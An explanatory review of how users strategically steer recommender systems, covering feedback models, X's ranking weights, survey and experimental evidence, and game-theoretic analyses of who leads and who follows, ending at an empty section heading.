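# Strategic Engagement with Recommender Systems: When Users Steer the Algorithm and When It Steers Them

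## How recommenders learn from engagement and what it means to steer one

A recommender system, or recommender, is an algorithm that chooses which items to show a person, such as the next video on TikTok, the next song on Spotify or the products on Amazon's front page. The company that runs it is called the platform. Recommenders learn from engagement, meaning anything a user observably does with an item, such as clicking on it, liking it or watching it to the end. A user who knows this can choose what she clicks on in order to change what the recommender shows her later. This is called steering, strategic engagement or strategization.

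*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a TikTok user who gives a heart to a video she did not enjoy because she wants more from its creator, and a Spotify listener who ignores a guilty-pleasure song because she fears being recommended a stream of similar ones. Their tastes have not changed, but they behave differently to influence what the recommender infers about them.

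### The feedback loop

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the process as a repeated game between a user and a platform. In each round, the recommender shows an item, the user responds, and both sides receive a payoff. The recommender then revises its estimate of the user with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and uses the new estimate to pick the next item.

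A recommender can change its estimate of a user sharply after one or two clicks. Suppose it distinguishes only cat lovers, who click on a cat video 80% of the time, from everyone else, who click 20% of the time, and starts with even odds on a new user. It updates those odds based on whether she clicks, regardless of why. If she clicks on one cat video, the probability that she is a cat lover rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. A second click raises it to about 0.94. If she had skipped the first video, it would have dropped to 0.2.

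The "For You" feed on X, the social network that used to be Twitter, runs a loop of this kind on a far larger scale. X announced the release of the feed's current source code on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In the documentation, X (2026) describes a neural network that takes in a user's engagement history and predicts, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen different actions. They include liking, replying, clicking, pausing over the post ("dwell"), tapping "not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum then turns the predictions into a score:

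$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives it. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The platform puts the highest-scoring posts in the feed and adds the user's reactions to the history it uses for the next prediction. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that, in the 2025 version of the code, about 1,700 posts are candidates each time a user opens the feed.

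*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. If a post had a 2% chance of drawing a reply from this user and a 20% chance of drawing a like, the reply would add 0.27 to the sum and the like 0.10. In the weights that X published in August 2026, the figure for replies was down to 5.0. A user can look up these weights but cannot change them. She can, however, change her own history, and through it the probabilities that the weights multiply.

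### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate expression of preference, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a tap on "not interested". Implicit feedback is what the recommender infers from ordinary use, such as how long a user watched, which song they skipped or what they bought. Most people do not bother to rate things, so explicit feedback is scarce, though clear. Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift. A user who never clicked on an item may not have seen it.

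Dislike is especially hard to infer. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) contrasts explicit dislikes, which are rare and deliberate, with skips and fast scrolling, which occur in every session but may reflect disinterest, inattention or something in the user's surroundings. Someone who puts her phone away because her train has arrived produces much the same data as someone who was bored.

The signals a recommender uses affect how a user can steer it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found that the 2023 code apparently did not use predicted dwell time but gave a high weight to the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap. A user could therefore improve her feed by spending a little time marking what she did not want. X now lists dwell time among the actions it predicts, so a user who wants to keep an interest out of her feed may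 have to scroll past related posts quickly as well as avoid liking them.

Users sometimes give implicit feedback deliberately, rather than as a by-product of browsing. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that they quickly skipped posts, or clicked on them, to change what came next. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback", meaning behaviour that looks like ordinary use but that the user intends as a message. A platform's servers record an intentional skip the same way as one made out of boredom. Researchers also disagree about how to classify likes, which Li and colleagues count as implicit feedback and *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* counts as explicit.

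### The exogeneity assumption

To learn from a skip, a recommender needs a rule for interpreting it. The usual rule rests on the exogeneity assumption that a user's response to an item depends on the item and her taste, not on the algorithm that picked it. If someone skips a video on YouTube, the assumption implies that she would have skipped it whichever algorithm had recommended it. YouTube can then attribute the skip to her taste and choose later videos accordingly.

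A strategic user breaks the assumption. In an example from Cen and colleagues, a user sees a cat video on Instagram that she would enjoy, but she doesn't click because she expects that showing interest would fill her feed with cat videos, and she prefers many other kinds of video. The recommender now has evidence that she is indifferent to something she likes. She would have clicked on the same video, with the same tastes, if she had believed that Instagram picked videos at random.

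Her behaviour also depends on what she thinks the recommender tracks. She may stop the cat video early if she thinks it tracks viewing time, but she can watch to the end without liking it if she thinks only likes and comments matter. Her theory can shape the data she produces even if it is wrong, which is why Cen and colleagues could test for steering with a music player by varying what they told listeners about the algorithm.

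A platform that notices selective liking might turn to signals that users do not think about, such as how fast they scroll. Cen and colleagues warned in their 2023 paper that this can backfire. Once users learn that scrolling counts, they may start to manage that too, leaving the platform with the same problem and less of their trust.

### Myopic and strategic users

A myopic user responds to each item for its own sake. (Some papers call her "naive".) Write $Z_t$ for the item she sees at step $t$, $B$ for a possible behaviour and $U(Z_t, B)$ for the utility that the behaviour gives her. Her rule is

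$$B_t = \arg\max_{B} \; U(Z_t, B),$$

where "arg max" means the choice that makes the expression largest. A strategic user takes into account how present engagement changes later recommendations. She chooses a whole policy $\pi$, meaning a plan for how to respond to any item she might see, so as to maximise her expected total over $T$ steps:

$$\pi^{\text{strat}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right].$$

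The two rules differ because the later items, $Z_2$, $Z_3$ and the rest, depend on what she did at step 1. Better items later can make up for a response that leaves her worse off now. Unlike the myopic rule, the strategic rule therefore depends on the algorithm and the number of steps.

In the cat video example, we can use invented numbers: clicking on a cat video is worth 1 to the user, clicking on anything else is worth 2, and not clicking is worth 0. If she clicks on the first cat video, she sees only cats from then on, and if she skips it, she sees only other things. Over $T$ steps, clicking on every video gives her a total of $T$, while skipping the first and clicking on the rest gives her $2(T-1)$.

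| Steps ($T$) | Click on the cat video | Pass it over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | click |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | either |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | pass |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | pass |

At $T = 1$ the myopic and strategic rules always coincide, because there is no later recommendation to influence. They can also coincide over longer horizons if honest clicks already bring a user the feed she wants, since a strategic user then has no reason to click differently. Platforms typically assume that users follow the myopic rule and treat the resulting behaviour as their true preferences.

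### Some terms from game theory

A user's best clicks depend on how the recommender reacts to them, and the best items for the recommender to show depend on how she clicks. Models of steering therefore use terms from game theory, the study of such situations.

A user type is a group of users with the same interests in a session. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working. In the evening, the same person may want to hear a favourite singer whose songs are too distracting for the office, and so belongs to a different type for that session. The recommender cannot observe the user's type directly and has to infer it from their engagement.

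A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the listener at work plays calm songs to the end and skips all others, the best response for a recommender that maximises listening time is to queue calm songs. These two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The recommender would lose listening time by playing anything else, and the listener already hears what she wants.

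In a Stackelberg game, a leader first commits to a strategy, and a follower then best responds to it. If a streaming service announced that it would learn only from likes, and its listeners then decided what to like, the service would lead. If a listener made a firm habit of skipping loud songs and the recommender adjusted, the listener would lead. Cen and colleagues let the platform commit first in their 2023 model, whereas Shirali lets the users commit first.

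A discount factor, usually written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how patient a player is. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a good song one step away is worth 0.9 of a good song now, and one ten steps away is worth about 0.35. The weights of all steps, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly how many steps ahead a player cares about, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 2 at $\gamma = 0.5$. If the cat example went on forever, clicking would be worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and passing $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so passing would be better only for a user with $\gamma$ above 0.5, which means an effective horizon longer than two steps.

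Some models leave out discounting. In the 2023 model of Cen and colleagues, the strategic user cares only about the recommendations she will get in the long run, once the recommender's estimate of her has settled. They reason that people think about how platforms use their data without much regard for when. If users discounted the future, a platform could discourage steering by waiting longer before it uses new clicks, but the delay would not deter a user who looks only at the long run.

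### Steering and fake profiles

Users steer a recommender to change their own feeds, whereas attackers with fake profiles exploit the same loop to change what other people see. A seller who wants to promote a product can create hundreds of accounts that give it top ratings. The accounts don't reflect anyone's taste, but they also rate popular items in an ordinary way so that they resemble real customers. A recommender that matches people with similar histories may then start suggesting the product to other shoppers.

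The person who skips the cat video wants better recommendations. Her click history is in one sense misleading, because it omits something she likes, but Cen and colleagues describe the aim of such behaviour as helping the algorithm learn her preferences. They distinguish it from the tactics of content creators, who adapt what they make, and from strategic classification, where people adapt to a decision rule, for instance to get a loan. Steering can affect other users as a side effect, because recommenders learn from many people at once.

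### What the recommender maximises

Even a skilled user influences only the recommender's estimate of her, and the platform decides how to use that estimate. Li and Gao explain that X's recommender predicts how a user will react to a post, but the platform judges how much each reaction is worth. Outsiders cannot always see that judgment. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. But when Bekavac and Mayer audited X's 2025 code, they found thirty ranking weights with a default of zero and none of the values in actual use. This showed them which kinds of engagement the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded.

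This need not be a problem for the user if her interests align with the platform's. In one example from the 2023 paper by Cen and colleagues, the platform earns a point for every click, while the user gains a point for clicking on something she likes and loses one for clicking on something she dislikes. A recommender that learns to show her more of what she likes can benefit both. But the platform earns the same point for either click, so maximising engagement does not in itself favour items she values over those that merely hold her attention. She adapts her clicks to the recommender while it adapts its choices to her clicks, and this loop could end up serving either her objective or the platform's.

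## Evidence that people change their behaviour to shape their feeds

Researchers cannot tell from a platform's logs how common steering is, so they have surveyed users and run an experiment that controlled what participants believed about the recommender. About half of those surveyed say they steer, and participants in the experiment behaved differently when they expected to get recommendations later. There is much less evidence on whether steering gets people a better feed.

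### The music-player experiment

For their 2024 experiment, Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways.

Cen and colleagues randomly varied what users believed about the algorithm and whether they expected recommendations later, because only strategic users should change their behaviour in response to these beliefs.

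At the start, some participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The others read that the study aimed to find out what music people like in general, so they had no reason to expect recommendations.

Everyone then listened for two five-minute sessions. The first was a warm-up, in which participants used the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, the researchers split them at random into three groups. The "likes" group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the "dwell" group read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A control group read nothing about the algorithm and carried on as before. Combining the three instructions with two descriptions of the study gave a 3-by-2 design with six conditions.

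In reality, the player drew songs at random from the same pool for everyone, whatever they clicked on. The groups therefore heard the same mix on average and differed only in the few sentences they had read. If the player had used a working recommender, participants who liked more songs would soon have heard different ones, and the researchers could not have told whether beliefs or the music had changed their behaviour.

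The table shows how each group differed from its comparison group on the five outcomes that Cen and colleagues had registered in advance.

| Behaviour in the second session | "Likes" group v control | "Dwell" group v control | Expecting recommendations v not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips in a song's first 5 seconds | no significant difference | no significant difference | +3.0 |
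| Other clicks, such as pausing or jumping within a song | no significant difference | no significant difference | +6.9 |
| Average time per song | no significant difference | no significant difference | about a fifth shorter |
| Variation in time per song | about a fifth lower (p = 0.06) | about a fifth higher (p = 0.06) | about a quarter lower |

On average, the "likes" group rated 11.7 songs, about 80% more than the "dwell" group's 6.4. The instructions had less effect on listening time. A listener who wanted to steer her recommendations through listening time would stay longer on songs she wanted more of and leave the rest sooner, so her listening times would vary more between songs even if the average did not rise. Listening times did vary more in the "dwell" group, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

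Participants who expected recommendations rated more songs and moved through them faster, as strategic users would. Cen and colleagues think these participants were sifting through the music to give the algorithm more feedback, giving up some enjoyment of the songs in front of them.

The two treatments also affected different people. In an unplanned analysis, 15% of the control group rated at most one song, compared with 4% of the "likes" group and 23% of the "dwell" group. Information about the algorithm therefore changed whether people used the buttons. The prospect of recommendations barely changed the share of people who hardly used the buttons, but it raised the share who rated more than 20 songs from 6% to 17%.

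### Did participants just follow the hints?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which is known as a demand effect. Someone who reads that an algorithm will use her likes may take this as a request to press "like" and do so more often, without caring about future recommendations.

Cen and colleagues reply that participants also changed behaviour that the instructions had not mentioned. The "dwell" group gave fewer likes, though its instructions referred only to listening time. The description that promised recommendations affected all five outcomes, though it did not mention any particular behaviour and participants did not know that others had read a different description. Cen and colleagues add that younger and older participants responded to it differently, which would be odd if both were following the same hint.

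This reply is more convincing for the promise of recommendations than for the instructions about likes and dwell time. If participants who want to please the researchers read that listening time now counts for more, they could easily conclude that the buttons count for less and stop pressing them.

If people press "like" to get better songs later, learning that likes matter should have the most effect on those who expect to receive songs. Cen and colleagues found no significant evidence of this, and the instructions changed the number of likes about as much among people who expected no songs. They suggest that participants brought habits from platforms where likes do shape the feed. That is plausible, but participants would produce the same pattern if they were just following the instructions.

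The experiment's best evidence for steering is therefore the effect of expecting recommendations. However, people who read that an algorithm is about to learn their taste may instead be paying closer attention. This could explain some of the extra pausing and jumping around within songs, but it fits less well with the shorter listening times.

### Who steered

Cen and colleagues expected younger people to steer more. They had planned to compare participants under 25 with the rest, but only 72 were that young, so they split the sample at 35 instead. Both age groups changed their behaviour when they expected recommendations. Participants under 35 made 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more among older participants. The older group added more likes and dislikes (4.4 compared with 2.7) and more of the other clicks, but these differences between the age groups were not statistically significant.

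How often people used music platforms made a clearer difference. People who used a platform more than once a week gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, while less frequent users gave only 1.5 more. This fits the idea that people weigh the benefits of steering, since frequent listeners presumably care more about good recommendations. However, the estimate is imprecise because the sample included only 200 infrequent users.

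People may also steer without being aware of it. After the experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. But those who did not report a change also gave more likes in the "likes" group and fewer in the "dwell" group, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and those who did. If that holds outside the laboratory, surveys will miss some steering.

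### What people say they do on real platforms

Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described steering on real platforms, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough. The question gave examples of steering, which may have prompted some people to say yes. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten sessions, and the share it counted as steering varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

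In their answers, participants described how they steer their recommendations. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song she hated, because she wanted to hear similar bands. Others withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked to avoid a feed full of the same artist. Some left a playlist running for a day or two to move their recommendations towards a genre. Several used private browsing or a second account to keep a passing interest, or a link from a friend, out of their main profile. One YouTube user deliberately liked and disliked the wrong videos to be unpredictable, then went to the subscriptions page for videos they wanted to watch.

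*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports similar tactics among TikTok users. In December 2022 and January 2023, the researchers surveyed people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received 118 responses and analysed the 100 that were complete. To avoid leading people towards an answer, they did not use the word "strategize" and asked directly about curating the feed only near the end.

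Nearly 60% of respondents said they did something to influence their future feed. The most common method, which 21% described, was to watch more of the kind of video they wanted to see. Another 17% used likes, follows, blocks or the "not interested" button. The sample was small and much older than TikTok's typical audience, with about half of the respondents in their forties, fifties or sixties, so the 60% is not a reliable estimate for TikTok users in general.

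Some respondents engaged with videos they did not care for. One pressed "like" on animal and comedy videos to get away from dark content for a while. Another watched videos in the "right" categories to the end even when they were dull, and skipped anything from the "wrong" ones. Others avoided videos on subjects that interested them. A respondent with a strong interest in religion preferred to pursue it somewhere less frivolous than TikTok, and a shop worker did not look up videos about retail because that would bring work into their free time. Haupt and colleagues used such answers to build a signalling model, in which people exaggerate what sets them apart from other users.

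The researchers asked about a private mode in which TikTok would not learn from what people watched, which gives an indirect measure of how many hold back. Around 30% said they would watch different things. Nine respondents would watch videos they now avoid because these would clog their feed, and another nine would explore new topics. Ten more would watch things they did not want to be associated with, such as embarrassing videos, which may have more to do with privacy than with steering. Fourteen said they would change nothing because they did not want to lose personalised recommendations.

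### People and their digital twins

A larger survey found similar figures for TikTok and Netflix. It was part of *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a project on whether language models can stand in for people in social research. The researchers asked 591 people about their behaviour on the two platforms and put the same questions to their digital twins. Each twin was a language model that answered as if it were that person, based on the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions.

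| Reported behaviour | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Rates items on TikTok to get more or fewer like them | 53% | 78% |
| Rates items on Netflix to get more or fewer like them | 54% | 99.5% |
| Scrolls faster past unwanted items on TikTok, or changes other behaviour | 51% | 96% |
| Scrolls faster past unwanted items on Netflix, or changes other behaviour | 31% | 94% |

The figures from human respondents measure steering more reliably for ratings than for scrolling, because respondents had to select wanting more or less of the same content as their reason for a rating. The scrolling figures may be too high. Peng and colleagues asked how people react to content they do not want to see in future, and someone might scroll past it quickly just because it is boring. People also give insincere likes for reasons other than steering. In one survey question, 11% of people said that on TikTok they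 watched or liked things they did not particularly enjoy to be polite or support the creator.

The twins' answers are poor evidence of how often people steer. On Netflix, their answers about steering with ratings were almost uncorrelated with those of their human counterparts (0.08), and a researcher who relied on them would conclude that nearly everyone steers there. The correlation was higher on TikTok, at 0.56, but 51% of the twins also answered that they never used TikTok. Since 96% reported a strategic reaction to unwanted TikTok videos, at least 47% must have given both answers. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the ways in which twins distort human behaviour, and steering appears to be a good example.

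### Folk theories of the algorithm

To steer a recommender, users need some idea of what it reacts to. Researchers call these informal explanations of how a system behaves "folk theories". The control group in the music-player experiment seems to have had one. Its members knew nothing about the algorithm, but they rated about three more songs than people who had read that listening time mattered, probably because they assumed that likes count, as they would on Spotify.

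Folk theories differ between platforms, and so do the tactics based on them. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms. Twenty said they ignored or swiped past posts as a signal, 19 ran searches to change their feed, and 14 deliberately clicked on things. Only two mentioned using likes in this way. Twelve stopped using a platform for a while or switched to another, which one of them described as letting the recommender cool down. One participant talked about topics aloud, hoping the platform would pick them up.

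Some users have theories about how a recommender groups people. Haupt and colleagues asked respondents what they would watch if they wanted TikTok to show them more sport, and offered only videos that were not about sport. Most chose a beard-cutting video in one scenario and a weight-loss video in another. To see less make-up content, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half explained their choices in terms of which videos are traditionally for men or for women. In effect, they were trying to imitate a type of user, on the theory that TikTok shows sport to anyone who behaves like a typical sports fan.

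Users have few ways to check such theories. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) points out that the algorithms behind most feeds are private. One TikTok user surveyed by Haupt and colleagues would click on a neglected topic, leave, click on it again and then search for it. The user did not know whether this worked, only that "it seems to".

People also disagree about how much control they have over their feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) believed that social media algorithms rely mainly on engagement. Those most satisfied with their news feeds tended to credit themselves, and one wrote that "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". Dissatisfied participants thought the algorithms had an agenda unrelated to what they wanted. People who already like their feeds may be quicker to take credit for them,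 so this does not establish that curating a feed makes people happier with it.

### Whether the attempts work

The music-player experiment could not test whether steering succeeds, because participants' clicks did not affect the songs they heard during the sessions. Cen and colleagues leave open whether steering makes users better off. The surveys record what people do and believe but do not compare their feeds with what they would have seen otherwise.

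Li and colleagues' interviewees had mixed experiences. One man watched a couple of videos about OpenAI on Douyin or a similar app, which then flooded him with content about AI. He stopped using the app for a time and saw less AI content when he came back. Another participant had searched so often for the anime series "Haikyuu!!" that her feed filled up with its merchandise. When she moved on to a different series and searched for that, the old recommendations kept coming. Neither could know how their feed would have changed if they had done nothing.

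Field evidence confirms that a temporary change in behaviour can alter a feed for longer than the change itself lasts. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a short campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this, and the mix of categories in their feeds shifted. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended, although the platform had not intended to increase it. The users were not trying to steer their feeds, so the experiment shows that feeds respond to behaviour but not that users can control how they change.

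A deliberate change to a feed may also wear off. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that unwanted topics came to dominate many TikTok feeds again once the test accounts stopped signalling disinterest. Users may therefore have to keep rejecting a topic to keep it away.

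## Who adapts to whom: the user or the recommender as leader

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the other side adapts to it. A user who keeps rejecting a topic until the recommender drops it from her feed is the leader. If she gives up and watches what it serves, the recommender leads. Her feed can differ depending on which side leads, even if her tastes are the same.

### Strategic classification

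In the standard model of people adapting to an algorithm, the algorithm's owner leads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets up a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and can change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies it.

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books in an applicant's home would help a school's admissions office predict who will succeed. But if the school announced that it counted books, parents could buy an attic full of them and leave them unread. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

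In the model, acceptance is worth $+1$ to Contestant and rejection $-1$. If he starts with features $x$ and Jury's rule is $f$, he moves to the features $y$ that maximise

$$f(y) - c(x, y),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of the change. Turning a rejection into an acceptance gains him 2, so he changes his features only if he can get accepted for less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to match what his original features merited, and it chooses the rule with his response in mind.

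Suppose each extra book costs 0.02, and the school wants to admit children whose homes already had more than 100 books. If it requires 100 books, any family that starts with at least one will buy the rest. If it requires 200, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worthwhile to buy the rest, so the school admits the right children, but many of their parents have to buy books that nobody will read.

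Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones, as with books. They prove that for arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. Most later work has kept the same order of play. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the common formulation as one in which Contestant always best responds to the published rule.

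Treating the rule-setter as the one who moves first makes sense for a school that sets its rule once a year and gives parents months to respond. But a recommender can revise its estimate of a user after every video, long before she changes her habits.

### The slower side leads

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. It calls a decision-maker "proactive" if it updates more slowly than the people it judges, and "reactive" if it updates faster. Time is divided into epochs, and in each one the slower side makes one move, then the faster side makes $\tau$ moves.

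If $\tau$ is large, the faster side can settle on its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore does best to choose the move that works out best for it once the faster side has responded, which is the problem a leader faces. When a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can write emails to get past it. But if the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, they need emails that will still get through after the filter has retrained on them.

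According to the main theorem, a proactive decision-maker ends up at the equilibrium in which it leads, while a reactive one ends up at the equilibrium in which the people lead. The proof assumes a large gap in speed between the two sides. It also assumes that people learn well enough from experience that their long-run average results are as good as those of the best single choice in hindsight.

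Leading is harder for the decision-maker than following. To lead, it has to discover how people will react, so in Zrnic and colleagues' method it makes small random changes to its rule, waits for the response and moves towards whatever lowers its loss. Their bound on its average shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many epochs. To follow, the decision-maker only has to keep fitting its model to the latest data. A platform that constantly retrains on fresh engagement may therefore be a follower even if nobody there chose that role.

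People sometimes take advantage of an algorithm that adapts to their behavior. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on Uber drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage, then logged back on once fares had surged.

Different parts of a feed also change at different speeds. On X, the predictions follow a user's latest reactions, so a user with steady habits can lead them. She can't lead the weights, which the platform changes much less often. It can therefore be reasonable to treat the platform as the leader when studying how users adapt to a fixed algorithm, as Cen and colleagues do, or the user as the leader when studying an algorithm with enough data to work out users' habits, as Shirali does.

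### When both sides gain from the reversal

Following can be better for the decision-maker too. Zrnic and colleagues show this with linear regression, where the decision-maker predicts an outcome from people's features and tries to minimise squared error. People want high predictions and can shift their features by up to a distance $B$ without changing the true outcome.

Suppose a single feature has a true coefficient of 1, and $B = 2$. If the decision-maker leads, people face a fixed coefficient and shift their feature by the full 2. The decision-maker anticipates this and lowers the coefficient to $1/(1+2^2) = 0.2$, so the shift raises the predictions for them by only 0.4.

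If people lead, they know that a shift of $m$ will make the decision-maker lower the coefficient to $1/(1+m^2)$. Their gain is $m/(1+m^2)$, which is largest at $m = 1$. They therefore shift by only 1, which leaves the coefficient at 0.5 and gains them 0.5. The decision-maker's predictions also improve, because the data contain less distortion.

| With $B = 2$ | Decision-maker leads | People lead |
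|---|---|---|
| Shift in the feature | 2 | 1 |
| People's gain in predicted outcome | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Decision-maker's loss, beyond unavoidable noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If $B$ is 1 or less, people shift as far as they can in either case, and the order of play makes no difference.

Zrnic and colleagues also study a classification problem in which only people with a negative label can shift their features. They prove that neither side does worse when people lead. They simulated this game for 50,000 epochs, with 200 moves by the faster side in each. When $B$ was 2 and positive cases made up 10% or 50% of the population, both sides did better when people led. When positive cases made up 90%, or when $B$ was 1, the equilibrium was the same whichever side led.

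These results come from two simple prediction problems and simulated people, so they do not show that platforms generally gain from following. Zrnic and colleagues also assume that people update at a fixed pace. If people could choose their pace and both sides wanted to lead, each might wait for the other, and the interaction might never start.

### A game with tempting and valued videos

When a recommender maximises engagement, its goal can conflict more sharply with the user's. Suppose it can serve either tempting videos, which she watches for longer, or videos she values more. She can engage with everything or refuse the tempting videos. Each cell in the table gives the user's payoff, then the recommender's, using invented numbers.

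| | Recommender serves tempting videos | Recommender serves valued videos |
|---|---|---|
| User engages with everything | 6, 10 | 10, 5 |
| User refuses tempting videos | 0, 0 | 10, 5 |

Suppose the user leads. If she commits to engaging with everything, the recommender earns 10 from tempting videos and 5 from valued ones, so it serves tempting ones and she gets 6. If she commits to refusing tempting videos, the recommender earns nothing from them and 5 from valued ones, so it serves valued ones and she gets 10.

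Now suppose the recommender leads and commits to tempting videos whatever the user does. Her best response is to engage, which gives her 6 instead of 0. The recommender gets 10, whereas committing to valued videos would give it only 5. The user therefore gets 6 when the recommender leads, compared with the 10 she gets when she leads.

Both outcomes are also equilibria when the two sides choose at the same time. If the recommender serves tempting videos and the user engages, neither gains by changing alone. The same is true if the recommender serves valued videos and the user refuses tempting ones. Which side leads determines which equilibrium they reach.

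As leader, the user does not have to refuse every tempting video. If she refuses each one with probability $q$, each earns the recommender $10(1-q)$ on average, which is less than 5 when $q$ is above one half. But the recommender has to believe she will keep refusing. Once a tempting video is on her screen, watching it gives her 6 and refusing gives her nothing, so she needs a firm habit of refusing.

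In the regression example, the decision-maker gained by following, but here the recommender earns 5 as a follower and 10 as a leader, so the platform has a reason to make the feed less responsive to refusals.

### What a leader can get from a learning algorithm

In practice, a recommender has to learn the user's strategy from her behaviour. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a player can gain against an opponent that learns. They measure the learner's performance by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned over all $T$ rounds with the best single action:

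$$\text{Regret} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{i,t} - r_{i_t,t} \right).$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is what action $i$ would have earned in round $t$, and $i_t$ is the action the learner took. A no-regret learner is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Several widely used learning algorithms are no-regret.

Deng and colleagues prove that, against any no-regret learner, a player can get arbitrarily close to her Stackelberg payoff per round, which is what she would get as leader. They assume that each of the learner's actions is its best choice in some situation. The player uses the leader's strategy, adjusting it slightly if the learner would otherwise be indifferent between two responses.

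If the user in the game above refuses every tempting video for 10,000 rounds, each one gives the recommender a payoff 5 lower than a valued video would. If the recommender's total regret is at most 500, it served at most 100 tempting videos, so the user's payoff averages at least 9.9 per round.

A player can sometimes do better than a leader by changing her behaviour partway through. This works against "mean-based" learners, which nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. In the following example from Deng and colleagues, each cell shows the player's payoff and then the learner's, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

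| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, $\varepsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives her a payoff of 2. But if she commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and her payoff is -2. If she commits to Bottom half the time or less, she cannot average more than 0, so her Stackelberg payoff is 0.

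Against a mean-based learner, the player can play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. In the first half, Left has the best record, so the learner plays Left and the player earns 0. After she switches, Left's tiny lead soon disappears. Middle now gives the learner 1 per round, but it needs the entire second half to make up its losses from the first. The learner therefore plays Right, whose total has stayed at 0, and the player earns 2 per round. She averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

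This trick doesn't work if the learner has only two actions, as the recommender does in the video game. It also fails against "no-swap-regret" learners, which meet a stricter standard: for each action they use, no other action would have done significantly better in the rounds where they used it. The mean-based learner violates this standard by playing Right in rounds where Middle would have done better.

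The learner in these theorems could also be the user. If she chooses whatever has worked best for her so far, while the platform plans ahead, the platform can exploit her in the same way.

A leader also has to know which strategy to commit to. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a player can find her Stackelberg strategy by playing repeatedly against a no-regret learner, but that this may take exponentially many rounds. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a leader facing two learners at once gets strictly less than her Stackelberg payoff.

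### Reacting slowly as a defence

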